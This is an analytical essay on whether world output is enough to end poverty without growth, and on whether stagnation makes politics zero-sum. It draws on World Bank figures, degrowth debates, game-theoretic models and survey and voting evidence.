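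An output of $25,600 a year is $70 a day, but measured household consumption is much lower because GDP also includes investment and public services, and household surveys miss some spending. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, the average person consumes about $22 a day and the average person in extreme poverty $1.95.

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, a line that replaced $2.15 when new price data came out (World Bank, *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines*, 2025). For upper-middle-income countries, it uses a line of $8.30. In rich countries the poverty line is roughly $30, and around 80% of people worldwide live below it (Arriagada, *Tracking how many people live on less than $3, $10, or $30*, 2026).

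The table shows how much of the world's household consumption it would take to lift everyone to each line.

| Poverty line per day | People below it | Cost of lifting them to the line |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 0.8 billion | 0.5% of world consumption |
| $8.30 | 3.7 billion | at most 11% |
| $30 | about 6.6 billion | impossible, because the average is only $22 |

The World Bank (2026) expects 9.8% of the world's people to be extremely poor this year, falling short of the poverty line by an average of $1.05 a day. Closing that gap would cost about 10 cents a day per person worldwide, out of an average of $22. A real programme would cost more, since nobody can see exactly how much each household lacks.

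The second cost uses the count of 3.7 billion people from the World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025). This cost is an upper limit because it assumes everyone between the two lines lives on exactly $3.00.

Today's output is more than enough to end extreme poverty, but much too small for everyone to live above a rich country's poverty line. Much of the disagreement about redistribution at a fixed output comes from people choosing different targets.

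### Living as people do in rich countries

In *The Illusion of "Degrowth" in a Poor and Unequal World*, an essay from 2017 that uses 2011 prices, the economist Branko Milanovic (2025) first supposes that everyone in the world reaches the median after-tax income of Western countries, about $14,600 a year. Only 9% of the world's people had more than that, and bringing everyone else up to it would take 2.7 times the world's output.

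If output can't rise, the highest income everyone could have is the world mean, which was $5,500. About 87% of people in the West had more than that. If everyone received the mean, the 27% of the world's people above it would lose almost two-thirds of their income on average, and the richest tenth would lose 80%. Milanovic imagines poor countries producing more and rich countries less, so that Western factories, trains and schools run a third of the time and people there work 13 hours a week.

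The loss would not have to be as bad as this picture suggests, because a country could keep its schools open and cut other things, and the free time would be worth something. Jason Hickel, whose arguments for degrowth prompted the essay, agreed in a reply on the website Resilience that redistribution would be the only way to end poverty if world output were fixed.

But the two-thirds loss assumes complete equality, which hardly anyone proposes. If everyone's income instead moved halfway to the mean, the losses would also halve, to about a third for people above the mean and 40% for the richest tenth. The world's Gini coefficient would fall from 0.65 to about 0.33, which is normal for a European country. Nobody would have less than $2,750 a year, or $7.50 a day, about four times the extreme poverty line of the time. This would still be an enormous loss for rich countries, though much smaller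 than the one Milanovic describes.

If total output stayed fixed, population growth would leave output per person almost a fifth lower by the time the world's population peaks in the UN's projection.

In Our World in Data's *How much economic growth is necessary to reduce global poverty substantially?* (2021), Max Roser asks instead how large the world economy would have to be for poverty to become as rare as it is in Denmark. At the time, 14% of Danes lived on less than $30 a day, compared with 85% of the world. Roser supposes that every country reaches Denmark's average income of $55 a day and its low inequality, with richer countries coming down to that level. Average income would have to rise about 3.5-fold, and the UN then expected 44% more people by 2100. The world economy would therefore have to be 5.1 times as large as in 2017, so total output would have to grow about 2% a year until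 2100.

If rich countries kept growing by 2% a year per person while the others caught up with Denmark, the world economy would become 7.2 times as large. Even with perfect equality at $30 a day, it would have to be 2.7 times as large. With today's average of $22 and the UN's newer population projection, that multiple falls to about 1.7. Only part of that drop is real, because $30 in the 2021 prices the World Bank now uses buys less than $30 in the 2011 prices Roser used.

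Redistribution within a poor country can't lift many people above a poverty line of $30 a day. Ethiopia's average income was $3.30 a day, so almost all Ethiopians would have stayed below that line however they divided their income.

### Counting goods instead of dollars

Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, reject the $30 line because it isn't based on what people need. PPP corrects for the prices of everything in an economy, including flights and restaurant meals, while poor people mostly buy food and housing. They cite the economic historian Robert Allen, who priced a subsistence basket in 2011 and found it cost $1.74 a day in Zimbabwe, $3.19 in Egypt and $4.02 in France, even after the PPP correction. Public services also matter, because someone on $30 a day can live decently where health care and housing are cheap or free, but perhaps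 not in the United States.

Their main historical example is China. The World Bank's method puts 88% of Chinese people in extreme poverty in 1981. A method based on the price of basic goods gives an average of only 5.6% for 1981–1990, when the state kept food and housing cheap, and a peak of 68% during the market reforms of the 1990s. These figures probably overstate the contrast, since official prices are a poor guide to what people could buy when goods were rationed, but the general point about prices still holds.

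Hickel and Sullivan start instead from a list of goods called "decent living standards". For a household of four, the list includes 60 square metres of housing, a cooker, a fridge-freezer, a washing machine and a laptop. It also includes enough food, a phone for everyone over ten, clean water, schools, hospitals and transport. They estimate that more than 80% of the world's people now lack at least one item. The table compares the energy and materials needed to provide everything on the list with what people use now. The first two rows come from studies that Hickel and Sullivan draw on, and the third is current world use divided equally among the 8.5 billion people they expect in 2050.

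| Per person per year | Energy (gigajoules) | Materials (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Decent living, ambitious version | 15 | 3.3 |
| Decent living, less ambitious version | 22 | 4.7 |
| Equal share of current world use | 49 | 11 |
| Current average in rich countries | 154 | 28 |

Providing decent living for everyone would take 30–44% of the energy and 29–42% of the materials that the world now uses. Allowing for the inequality that people consider fair adds another 40%. The ambitious version of the estimate assumes the most efficient technology available and, for materials, vegetarian diets and a shift of about half of all car travel to public transport. Hickel and Sullivan's claim that everyone could have three times the decent minimum within current use is true only of this version. With today's widely used technology, three times the minimum would take about 130% of current energy use.

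The physical figures are closer to Milanovic's than one might expect. Dividing the world's energy equally would cut energy use in rich countries by about 68%, close to the two-thirds loss he gives. Hickel and Sullivan get a milder result mainly because they require a minimum rather than equality.

Everyone could reach that minimum without rich countries using less. If the roughly 1.1 billion people in rich countries kept using 154 gigajoules of energy each, the other 7.4 billion could use about 34 gigajoules each within the current world total, well above the 22 they need. They would also have enough materials. The case for cutting consumption in rich countries therefore rests on the environment, not on a shortage of resources for the poor.

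Hickel and Sullivan's argument is weaker where it uses energy and materials to measure productive capacity. The list counts health care as hospital floor space and education as ten square metres of school per pupil. Nurses and teachers use little energy, but a country needs millions of them, and their work is part of output. The estimates show that the world has enough energy and materials for everyone to live decently, but not that it already produces enough. Hickel and Sullivan don't estimate the GDP that decent living would take, and they accept that total output in poor countries has to rise.

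The two calculations are compatible. Roser measures what it would take for most people to have the spending power of Danes, who also buy holidays and restaurant meals, while Hickel and Sullivan measure what it would take for everyone to have a fridge, a doctor and a warm home. A family could have everything on Hickel and Sullivan's list and still count as poor in Denmark.

### If only poor countries grow

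Both sides want poor countries to produce more, so the practical question is what rich countries should do in the meantime. Suppose, in round numbers, that a sixth of the world's people live in rich countries that produce $70,000 per person. To match today's world average, the other countries must produce about $16,700 per person.

If total world output is fixed and the poorer countries grow by 3% a year, output in the rich countries has to fall by 3.6% in the first year and faster after that. With a constant population, the two groups would reach the same output per person after about 14 years, when the rich countries would have lost 63% of their output.

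If only the rich countries stop growing, nobody's income has to fall. The others could catch up by 2100 with growth of 1.9% a year per person, a rate that many countries have exceeded for decades. But world output would then have grown by about 1.6% a year, to more than three times its present size, and most of the environmental problem would remain.

*Prosperity within limits* (2026), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, studies a future of roughly this kind. In its main scenario, output per person in all countries converges to €60,000 by 2100, close to the level of today's richest countries. The paper examines how this could happen with less than 2 °C of warming. Piketty and other researchers at the Lab have also published a plan for equality within planetary boundaries. Parrique (2026), in *A response to the World Inequality Lab*, praises the plan but argues that its logic leads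 further towards degrowth than the researchers admit.

Trade would become harder for some poor countries. If rich countries' output stayed flat, their imports would probably stay roughly flat too, and a clothing exporter such as Bangladesh could sell them more only by taking customers from its rivals. South Korea got rich partly by selling to growing Western markets, but later exporters would have to sell more to one another. This is possible, since the poorer countries in this example already produce more than half of world output.

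Hickel and Sullivan see an advantage in weaker demand from rich countries, which get a net 43% of the materials they use from poorer countries. Land that now produces beef for export could grow food for local people. But poor countries use their export earnings to buy medicines and machines and to repay foreign debts, so they would need time, and probably debt relief, to make the change.

Growth in poor countries would also have to reach the poorest people, which it often hasn't. World consumption per person has risen about 70% since 1990, while average consumption among the extremely poor has risen only 10%. This comparison is partly misleading, because anyone who rises above $3.00 a day leaves the group. Still, the World Bank finds that consumption among the poorest in sub-Saharan Africa hardly grew between 2019 and 2025. If economies keep growing as they did in 2015–24, more people will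 be extremely poor in 2030 than today, according to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a news report on the Bank's latest findings.

On the figures above, using aid to bring everyone up to $3.00 a day would cost about $310 billion a year at PPP, or less than half a percent of the rich countries' output. That is below the UN's aid target of 0.7% of GDP, which most rich countries are unwilling to meet, according to Our World in Data. As with investment in clean energy, growth would make the cost easier to bear, but a rich country could afford it without growth.

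Aid on this scale could end extreme poverty but could not close the gap between countries. In this example, giving 0.7% of the rich countries' output to the others would raise the others' income by only about 0.6%, and that income would have to quadruple for them to catch up.

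## Why might politics become zero-sum without growth?

Most rich countries are unwilling to give 0.7% of their output in aid, even while their economies grow. If total output stopped growing, a government could no longer raise one group's income without lowering another's, and disputes like the one over aid could spread to pensions, wages and schools. Economists have given several separate reasons why politics might then become zero-sum, some much stronger than others.

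### Losers who can block a reform

The economist Lester Thurow examined zero growth in a paper for the US Congress in 1976 and developed his argument in *The Zero-Sum Society* (1980). He thought America's economic problems had solutions, but that each one would make some group poorer and that this group could usually block it. In a passage reprinted in Retirement Income Journal's *Quote of the Week* (2012), he wrote that politicians can share out gains, but that when they have to share out large losses, "our political system is paralyzed".

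Losses are hard to share out partly because they fall unevenly. A review of the book in the London Review of Books gives the example of higher energy prices, which make rich people a little poorer and poor people much poorer, and hurt the cold American North-East far more than the West. Each remedy shifts the burden again and so has its own opponents.

Growth weakens this opposition because people who lose from a reform soon recover. Suppose a reform raises the incomes of four-fifths of people by 2% and lowers everyone else's by 3%. If all incomes also grow by 2% a year, the losers regain their old income after about 18 months. Without growth they stay 3% poorer, which gives them a reason to fight the reform for years.

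But this reform raises total income. If everyone initially earned 100, then for every 100 people the winners together gain 160 and the losers together lose 60, so the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Thurow's argument therefore needs the further assumption that such compensation fails. It often does, since a coal miner has little reason to trust that the next government will keep paying. When a policy only moves income from one group to another, full compensation would undo it.

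Thurow was describing a country whose economy was still growing. *No-Frills Socialism*, a hostile review in Reason, says real income per person grew 16% between 1972 and 1978, or about 2.5% a year, though it also mentions official figures showing that the average worker's take-home pay was lower than it had been a decade earlier. Fast growth before then had also done little to raise the poorest families' share of income. According to the London Review of Books, the poorest fifth of American families received 5% of all family income in 1947 and 5.2% in 1977.

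The paralysis also ended quickly. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and proposed cuts in welfare, food aid and public jobs that the Congressional Budget Office estimated would hurt 20 to 25 million people, most of them poor. As the reviewer pointed out, the new government was able to decide who should become poorer. A country without growth might get deadlock, as Thurow feared, or a government that places the losses on the people least able to resist.

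### Comparing ourselves with the past

In *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006), a lecture based on his 2005 book, the economist Benjamin Friedman starts from the two comparisons that may explain Easterlin's paradox. People judge their living standards by how they or their families used to live and by how others live now. Friedman assumes that these comparisons are substitutes, so someone doing well by one cares less about the other.

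When most people's incomes rise, they worry less about their rank and resist less when immigrants, minorities or the poor get ahead. If incomes stagnate, people can compete only for rank, and one person can rise in rank only if another falls.

Growth can hide a large fall in relative income. If average incomes grow by 2% a year, they are 81% higher after 30 years. Someone whose income relative to the average is 45% lower than their parents' was then still lives about as well as their parents did. Without growth, anyone who falls behind at all is poorer than their parents were.

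Friedman has evidence for both kinds of comparison but calls the idea that they are substitutes "simply an assumption", which he supports with history. The table shows how he divides up American history in *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, with some details from the lecture.

| Period | Living standards of most Americans, according to Friedman | Society and politics |
|---|---|---|
| 1865 to about 1880 | rising | wider opportunities and freedoms after the Civil War |
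| 1880s and 1890s | stagnant or falling | segregation laws in the South, agitation against immigrants, Catholics and Jews |
| About 1900 to 1914 | rising | a more welcoming mood, and high schools to "Americanize" immigrants |
| 1920s | stagnant or falling | a revived Ku Klux Klan, immigration quotas by national origin |
| 1930s | falling sharply | the New Deal, which extended opportunity and strengthened democracy |
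| 1945 to about 1970 | rising | immigration reform, and voting rights that black Southerners could actually use |
| 1980s and early 1990s | stagnant or falling | right-wing militias, new hostility to immigrants |

Friedman points to Germany, where modern antisemitism first became a political force during the stagnation of the 1870s and 1880s. The Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and came to power only after the Great Depression began. France had also stagnated for years before the Vichy regime took over and collaborated with the Germans.

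Friedman acknowledges that 1930s America is an exception. He suggests that so many Americans were in trouble at once that they felt they were on the same sinking ship. That may be true, but the Depression hit Germany harder than any other European country, and most Germans did not respond with solidarity. A theory that explains both outcomes must predict which shared disasters will unite people. An Equitable Growth review of his book also cites signs that solidarity could have failed in America too.

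The 1920s fit Friedman's argument badly too. Congress passed the first immigration quota law in 1921, during a short depression, but it passed the harsher one in 1924, when output had more than recovered. Friedman would presumably reply that total output is the wrong measure. In the early 2000s, for instance, American output grew by 2.6% a year for five years while real incomes fell for more than half of Americans. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that growth alone does not bring the benefits he describes.

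In 2006 Friedman predicted that China, if it kept growing, would become significantly more liberal and democratic within his listeners' lifetimes. That period isn't over, but so far output per person in China has roughly tripled and the Communist Party has tightened its control.

### Interest groups and rent seeking

Mancur Olson explained in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) why organised groups so often try to capture income instead of creating it. Take a group that receives 1% of national income. If it campaigns for a policy that raises output by $1 million, it gets about $10,000. If it campaigns for a subsidy or tariff that moves $1 million to it from everyone else, it gets the full $1 million and bears only 1% of any damage to the economy, so it gains as long as the damage is below $100 million.

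Such groups form slowly because each possible member would rather let others do the organising. Olson therefore expected them to accumulate in countries that stayed politically stable for long periods, where they would slow growth and "make political life more divisive", in a line quoted by the blogger Christopher Wink. He thought Germany and Japan grew so quickly after 1945 partly because dictatorship and war had destroyed their old lobbies.

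In Olson's account, interest groups cause slow growth. To conclude that an end to growth would increase rent seeking, we need a further argument. Growth may give groups a better use for their money than lobbying. A steel company in a growing market can spend money on a new mill or on lobbying for a tariff. If the market stops growing, a new mill would have no new customers, but a tariff would be as valuable as before. If so, rent seeking and stagnation could each make the other worse.

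In a 1963 article called "Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force", Olson argued that fast growth can unsettle politics because it creates many losers as well as winners and uproots both from the communities that had restrained them. A weaver who lost his work to a power loom would probably still feel aggrieved even if average income rose.

### What rivals stand to lose

Rivals sometimes take less than they could because they will need each other's cooperation later. Growth can make that cooperation more valuable. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

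Two parties share power, and each earns 1 this year. If they continue to cooperate, their incomes grow at a rate g. Each party values income a year away at δ (delta) times as much as income today, and δ is 0.95. Next year's cooperation is then worth δ(1 + g) to each party now, the year after that is worth the square of this, and so on for ever. The total is

1 / (1 − δ(1 + g)).

Either party could instead seize everything, gaining 25 years' worth of today's income at once and nothing afterwards. It cooperates only if the total above is at least 25, so δ(1 + g) must be at least 0.96.

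| Growth per year | δ(1 + g) | Value of cooperating, in years of today's income | Does cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | 0.941 | 17 | no |
| 0% | 0.950 | 20 | no |
| 1% | 0.960 (just under) | 24.7 | no |
| 2% | 0.969 | 32 | yes |
| 3% | 0.979 | 47 | yes |

Cooperation breaks down when growth falls below about 1.05%. But slightly more patient parties would cooperate without any growth. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.97, they would value the future at 33 years' income, more than the 25 years' income they could seize. Parties would also cooperate without growth if they could seize only 19 years' income. Whether politics can manage without growth therefore depends on how strongly other factors, such as patience and limits on what can be seized, restrain the parties.

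The example's result also depends on treating every extra dollar as equally valuable. If satisfaction follows the logarithm of income, losing half of one's income hurts as much in a rich future as in a poor one. Growth then doesn't affect whether people cooperate, provided that those who break the deal are left with a fixed fraction of what they would have had. If the value of extra income falls faster than that, growth makes cooperation harder, because people who expect to be rich have less to fear from losing the same fraction of their income.

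The argument therefore applies better to firms than to families. A firm discounts future income at the rate of return, r, so its decisions depend on the gap between r and the growth rate, g. As with Piketty's argument about inequality, an end to growth changes little if r falls by as much as g does.

### When growth itself leads to conflict

The economists Delgado-Vega and Lee (2026), in *When Growth leads to Zero-Sum Conflict*, argue that growth can instead come first, causing zero-sum conflict that then ends growth. The details here come from a 2025 draft of the paper, which they first circulated as Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024).

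Two players own shares s and 1 − s of a pie of size π. In every period, each player chooses between two actions without knowing the other's choice:

- enlarge the pie by a fixed amount ω (omega), or
- try to enlarge their own share by a fixed amount κ (kappa), at the other's expense.

If both players try to enlarge their shares, their efforts cancel out and nothing changes. Each player then receives their share of the pie, and the next period starts from the new shares and the new size of the pie, which never shrinks.

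Consider a player with share s who only cares about this period. By going for a larger share, the player gives up s × ω, their part of the growth they would have created, and gains κ × (π + ω), an extra slice of the pie. This trade-off is the same whatever the other player does. Going for the larger share pays when κ(π + ω) is greater than sω, which means when

π > (ω/κ)s − ω.

A bigger pie makes each extra slice more valuable, while the reward for enlarging the pie stays the same. Suppose the shares are equal, ω is 1 and κ is 1/32, or about three percentage points. Conflict then starts at a pie size of 16 − 1 = 15. The table gives the players' incomes for one pie below that size and one above it.

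| Choices | Pie of 10 | Pie of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both enlarge the pie | 6.00 each | 11.00 each |
| One enlarges the pie, the other goes for a larger share | 5.16 and 5.84 | 9.84 and 11.16 |
| Both go for a larger share | 5.00 each | 10.00 each |

With a pie of 10, each player does better by enlarging it, whatever the other does. With a pie of 20, each does better by trying to take a larger share, and they end up with 10 each when they could have had 11. The second case is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

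Patient players who meet repeatedly can usually escape a prisoner's dilemma, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. The threat is weak in this model because a player who has grabbed a larger share can keep it for ever by answering every later grab by the other player with one of their own, so the worst possible punishment is an end to growth. The growth that cooperation would still bring is worth a fixed amount, but the gain from a grab rises with the size of the pie and eventually exceeds it.

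By the numbers above, two players who value the next period at 95% of this one cannot both cooperate beyond a size of about 620. At 99%, the limit rises to about 3,180, so patience seems to help, at least so far.

But the players can foresee that limit. Just before they reach it, they know that cooperation is about to end whatever they do, so they have no future cooperation to protect. Each therefore goes for a larger share, which is the best move for now. Cooperation then ends one step earlier, and the same reasoning applies to the step before that. However patient the players are, this reasoning stops applying only at a size of 15, below which enlarging the pie benefits each player immediately and nobody has to trust anyone.

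If the players' shares are unequal, the one with less starts the conflict because it gains little from growth. The other keeps increasing the total while its own share shrinks. Growth slows, the shares become more equal, and eventually both players fight.

The result is the same if the pie has a fixed maximum size. If a known physical limit will end growth, players in this model may stop cooperating long before they reach it. In real life nobody knows when growth will end, so reasoning backward from that point would be much less certain.

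A more important limitation is that the pie grows by a fixed amount. When both players cooperate, it grows by 2 per period, which is 20% of a pie of 10 but only 10% of a pie of 20. Delgado-Vega and Lee find that cooperation can continue if the pie can grow by a constant percentage and this percentage is high enough. Their model is therefore closer to the example of the two parties than it first seems, since in both, cooperation is in danger when growth is small compared with what there is to take. In the model, though, the conflict starts while the economy is still growing. This makes it the more worrying case if output per person in rich countries now rises by a constant amount each year, as some recent evidence suggests.

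Some of the paper's evidence supports the idea that wealth by itself causes fights. In 1961 new money from the Kennedy administration set off a serious conflict inside the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, an American civil rights group. A study of protest organisations in New York State between 1960 and 1986 found that they competed more when resources were plentiful, contrary to the study's hypothesis.

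The evidence from advertising is harder to interpret. Cigarette companies mostly advertised smoking in general until 1940, while the market was taking off, but by the 1960s they were trying to take one another's customers. Fast-food chains made a similar change in the early 1980s. By then these markets were large, as the model requires, but they were also growing slowly, so the examples equally support the usual view that slow growth causes conflict.

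### Contests that growth cannot end

Some contests are zero-sum however fast the economy grows. Their prizes include high rank, top jobs and houses in the best locations, which the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). No amount of growth can satisfy everyone's desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership, according to the book's chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*.

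Suppose a town has 100 houses with a sea view and 1,000 families who want one. If every family's income doubles, the price of the houses rises and the same 100 families live in them. Competition of this kind can also waste resources. If 100 people compete for ten good jobs and each spends an extra year studying just to stay ahead of the rest, together they lose 100 years of work, and there are still only ten jobs.

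As people satisfy their material needs, they spend more of their income on positional goods. In *Social Limits to Growth*, an essay on the book, Jackson describes these goods as a growing part of consumption in Western societies. Hirsch thinks that rank matters more to people as they get richer, while Friedman thinks that people who are getting richer care less about it. They could both be right if growth calms people while it lasts but a high level of income makes them more competitive. In that case, people in a rich country that stopped growing would still be more competitive, but would no longer have growth to calm them.

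Hirsch's critics think he exaggerated. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, attacks the idea that growth is only rising prices for scarce positional goods. Growth clearly involves more than that, since most people in rich countries now live longer and own things that nobody could buy in 1976. The journalist Timothy Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, objects that Hirsch defined positional goods far too broadly. Higher education was one of Hirsch's main examples, because employers had begun to ask for degrees for jobs that once required only a high school diploma. But a nursing degree also teaches people to look after patients, and that training remains useful when more people have the degree.

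Lee adds that Hirsch never shows why we should treat these contests as a problem to solve rather than a fact of life. In *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, Nye goes further and regards competition for positional goods as a way of spreading the benefits of growth. This is less convincing for goods such as seaside houses, because when rich people outbid one another for a house, most of the money goes to its previous owner, who is probably rich too.

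Positional contests are zero-sum with or without growth, so they give little reason to expect politics to get worse if growth merely stopped. But CUSP's *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?* points out that limits on emissions can make ordinary consumption zero-sum too. Under a fixed cap on aviation emissions, for example, one family can fly more only if another flies less or aircraft become cleaner. A steady-state economy would have many such caps, even if its monetary output still rose slowly.

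### Why a flat economy might still cooperate

Friedman's examples of stagnation come mostly from societies that expected growth and didn't get it. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that people eventually get used to whatever becomes their permanent situation, and uses it to explain why growth does not make them happier. If Smith is right, people could also get used to flat incomes. After a generation or two, they would no longer be disappointed by an unchanged income, since their parents' incomes hadn't grown either.

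This would help with the average but not with the people who fall below it. If the distribution of income stays the same and children's ranks don't depend on their parents', about half of all children in a flat economy will be poorer than their parents were. The first few decades are probably the most dangerous, when people still hold promises and debts based on expected growth.

Institutions can also make conflict less rewarding. In the example of the two parties, cooperation survived zero growth if either could seize only 19 years' income, a limit that a constitution or an independent court might enforce. In Delgado-Vega and Lee's model, halving the share that a player can grab in one period only postpones conflict, raising the size of the pie at which it starts from 15 to 31. To prevent conflict when the pie grows by fixed steps, institutions would have to keep making grabbing harder as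 the pie grew.

Olson's theory suggests another remedy, making interest groups bigger. A group that receives half of national income bears half of any damage it does to the economy, so it loses from a policy that costs the economy more than twice what the group captures. Olson called such groups "encompassing". According to Econlib, he used them to explain why Sweden grew well after the Second World War although its lobbies had survived intact. Nearly all unionised manual workers belonged to one large organisation, and employers' organisations were similarly broad, so neither side could ignore the economy as a whole.

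Politics in a flat economy is not automatically zero-sum, because people have to produce the same output again every year, and they can do so only if they continue to trade and work together. Suppose one group receives 40% of an output of 100, then starts a fight that raises its share to 44% but reduces output to 90. The group ends up with 39.6, slightly less than the 40 it had before. Groups can also both gain by exchanging things they value differently, for instance when workers accept lower pay in return for a shorter week.

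A shared interest in avoiding damage gives people a strong reason not to start a general strike or a civil war, where everyone can see the losses. It does much less to prevent the small tariffs and subsidies that Olson worried about, because each costs the average person too little to notice.

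## Does slow growth in fact breed zero-sum politics?

If Friedman is right that people mind others' gains less when they are getting richer themselves, slow growth should change both what people believe and how they vote. Large surveys and election records support both predictions, but most of the measured effects of slow growth are small. Larger political swings have followed banking crises.

### The image of limited good

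The most detailed study of zero-sum beliefs builds on the work of the anthropologist George Foster, who wrote about rural Mexico in the 1960s. Foster proposed that people in many societies hold an "image of limited good", the belief that total wealth is fixed, so work and trade can only move it from one person to another. If a neighbour buys a second cow, they assume someone else has become poorer. Where land is scarce and technology hardly changes, this is often close to the truth. Foster connected the belief with envy, witchcraft and fear of the evil eye.

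Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, looked for the same belief in a rich country. They expected it to be more common among people who had lived through stagnation than among those who had seen growth. They also expected parents to pass it on, so that it could outlast the conditions that produced it.

Between 2020 and 2023 they surveyed about 20,400 Americans online. Respondents rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with four statements:

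- When one ethnic group gets richer, other groups generally pay for it.
- When non-citizens do better economically, American citizens generally pay for it.
- When one country makes more money from trade, the other generally makes less.
- When one income class gets wealthier, other classes usually pay for it.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, although the statements appeal to different political camps. Chinoy and colleagues therefore combined the answers into an index from 0 (least zero-sum) to 1 (most). The average score was 0.51, and the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically are from the average, was 0.21. Democrats scored somewhat higher than Republicans, but both parties included people with very high and very low scores.

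### More redistribution and less immigration

Zero-sum thinkers want more redistribution and more help for women and Black Americans, both usually left-wing positions, but they also want stricter limits on immigration. The table shows how much policy views differ between people with the lowest and highest possible zero-sum scores. Each policy index also runs from 0 to 1, and the comparison holds age, income, education and party constant. The last column leaves out the zero-sum statement closest to the policy, because otherwise the two indexes would partly measure the same opinion.

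| Policy view and group | All four statements | Without the closest statement |
|---|---|---|
| Support for redistribution, household income below $25,000 | +0.13 | +0.04 |
| Support for redistribution, household income above $100,000 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Opposition to immigration, no recent immigrants in the family | +0.17 | +0.07 |

These differences are modest, given that they compare opposite ends of the scale. Still, zero-sum thinking tended to predict policy views better than the other beliefs in the survey, such as trust in government or whether success depends more on luck than on effort. Self-interest doesn't explain the pattern, because the link between zero-sum thinking and support for redistribution is stronger among the rich, who would pay for it.

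Zero-sum thinking can lead people to support both redistribution and limits on immigration. If the rich gained their money at other people's expense, a tax on them returns some of what they took. By the same reasoning, keeping immigrants out protects citizens if immigrants can gain only at citizens' expense. Republicans who score high on zero-sum thinking are more open to redistribution than other Republicans, while Democrats who score high are more opposed to immigration than other Democrats and were more likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2016.

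In a society with a fixed output, zero-sum beliefs could help a government win support for sharing income among its citizens, but could also make those citizens less willing to share it with newcomers. The beliefs would also be more accurate than they are now, at least about the division of total income. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), Chinoy warned against dismissing such beliefs as irrational, since people have reasons for adopting them.

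### Four generations of family history

The survey also asked where respondents' parents and grandparents grew up, what work they did and how their incomes compared with those of other families. The questions about the grandparents' childhood homes also gave Chinoy and colleagues some information about the great-grandparents.

| Family experience | Difference in the zero-sum index |
|---|---|
| Respondent immigrated to the United States | −0.044 |
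| A parent immigrated | −0.030 |
| A grandparent immigrated | no clear difference |
| Respondent's household is one step higher on a five-step income scale than the parents' was | −0.022 |
| Respondent reports an enslaved ancestor, all respondents | +0.083 |
| Respondent reports an enslaved ancestor, Black respondents only | +0.020 |

The figures for slavery are the least certain, because they depend on what people know and choose to report. Among Black respondents, 44% didn't know whether they had enslaved ancestors, and the analysis counts them as having none. The 6% of white respondents who reported an enslaved ancestor, a category that could include indentured servants or prisoners of war, scored 0.144 higher. Some of them may have reported one because they already saw the world as a struggle between winners and victims. Census records, which don't depend on what respondents say about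 their ancestors, show a similar pattern. People who grew up in counties where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860 have higher scores today.

The result on income is the most relevant to a world without growth. Families that moved up the income scale are less zero-sum in their thinking, but families that moved down are not clearly more so. The scale measures income relative to other families, so a family can move up even if total income is flat. If the association is causal, a flat economy where families often change places might have fewer zero-sum thinkers than one where they stay put. Chinoy and colleagues don't know why moving down has so little effect.

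### Growing up without growth

Younger Americans think in more zero-sum terms than older ones, and they also grew up with slower income growth. Before 1970, incomes among the poorer half of Americans grew by between 12% and 88% per decade. Since then, they have changed by between −5% and 14% per decade.

This comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about growth. Americans of the same age all lived through the same national growth, so the survey can't separate the effect of growth from the effect of being young. And American output per person kept rising after 1970 while income growth for the poorer half nearly stopped, so the pattern may owe more to rising inequality than to slow growth.

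To separate age from growth, Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, in which people in 72 countries placed themselves on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with the average growth of output per person in each respondent's country during the respondent's first 20 years of life.

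The growth test uses data on 91,029 people to examine whether generations that saw unusually fast growth in childhood are less zero-sum than their compatriots. It controls for age and sex and uses two sets of fixed effects, which are statistical controls for everything that members of a group have in common. The first set covers each country in each round of the survey, so the test compares only people interviewed in the same country at about the same time. The second covers each year of birth, which removes the effect of anything that people born in the same year share worldwide.

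People who grew up with slower growth are more inclined to zero-sum thinking, but only slightly. Each extra percentage point of annual growth in childhood lowers their zero-sum score by 0.0037 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.001. Someone who grew up with no growth instead of 2% a year would score about 0.007 higher, or 0.011 higher at the upper end of the margin of error. The effect is statistically clear because the sample is large, but it is too small to notice in a conversation, and probably in an election.

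The single question may also miss much of what the American index measures. When Chinoy and colleagues asked the same 8,801 Americans the single question and the index questions, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.18. Growth could have a larger effect on zero-sum thinking defined more broadly, but that would need its own evidence.

### Slow growth and the far right

Voting shows how people act on their beliefs, although a vote for an extreme party is only a rough sign of zero-sum politics. In *Growth and Extremism*, Brueckner and Gruener (2016) used twice-yearly surveys of voting intentions in 16 European countries between 1970 and 2002. They used fixed effects for each country and period to control for lasting national differences and for events that affected all of Europe, such as the end of the Cold War.

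Support for far-right parties was about 0.14 percentage points higher when growth in output per person over the previous two quarters was one percentage point lower. Average support was only 1.6%, so this change is noticeable for a small party but would barely affect a parliament. In a later version that controlled for immigration, the effect was about 0.3 points. Support for the far left didn't change systematically, and a country's level of income made no difference.

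Political turmoil can also slow growth, which would produce the same pattern. Brueckner and Gruener therefore looked at changes in growth caused by world oil prices, since price rises hurt countries more if they import a lot of oil. The effect was at least as large. Rao, Raschky and Tombazos (2018), in *Political extremism and economic activity*, used world mineral prices in a similar way and concluded that small changes in output per person have a large impact on far-right votes.

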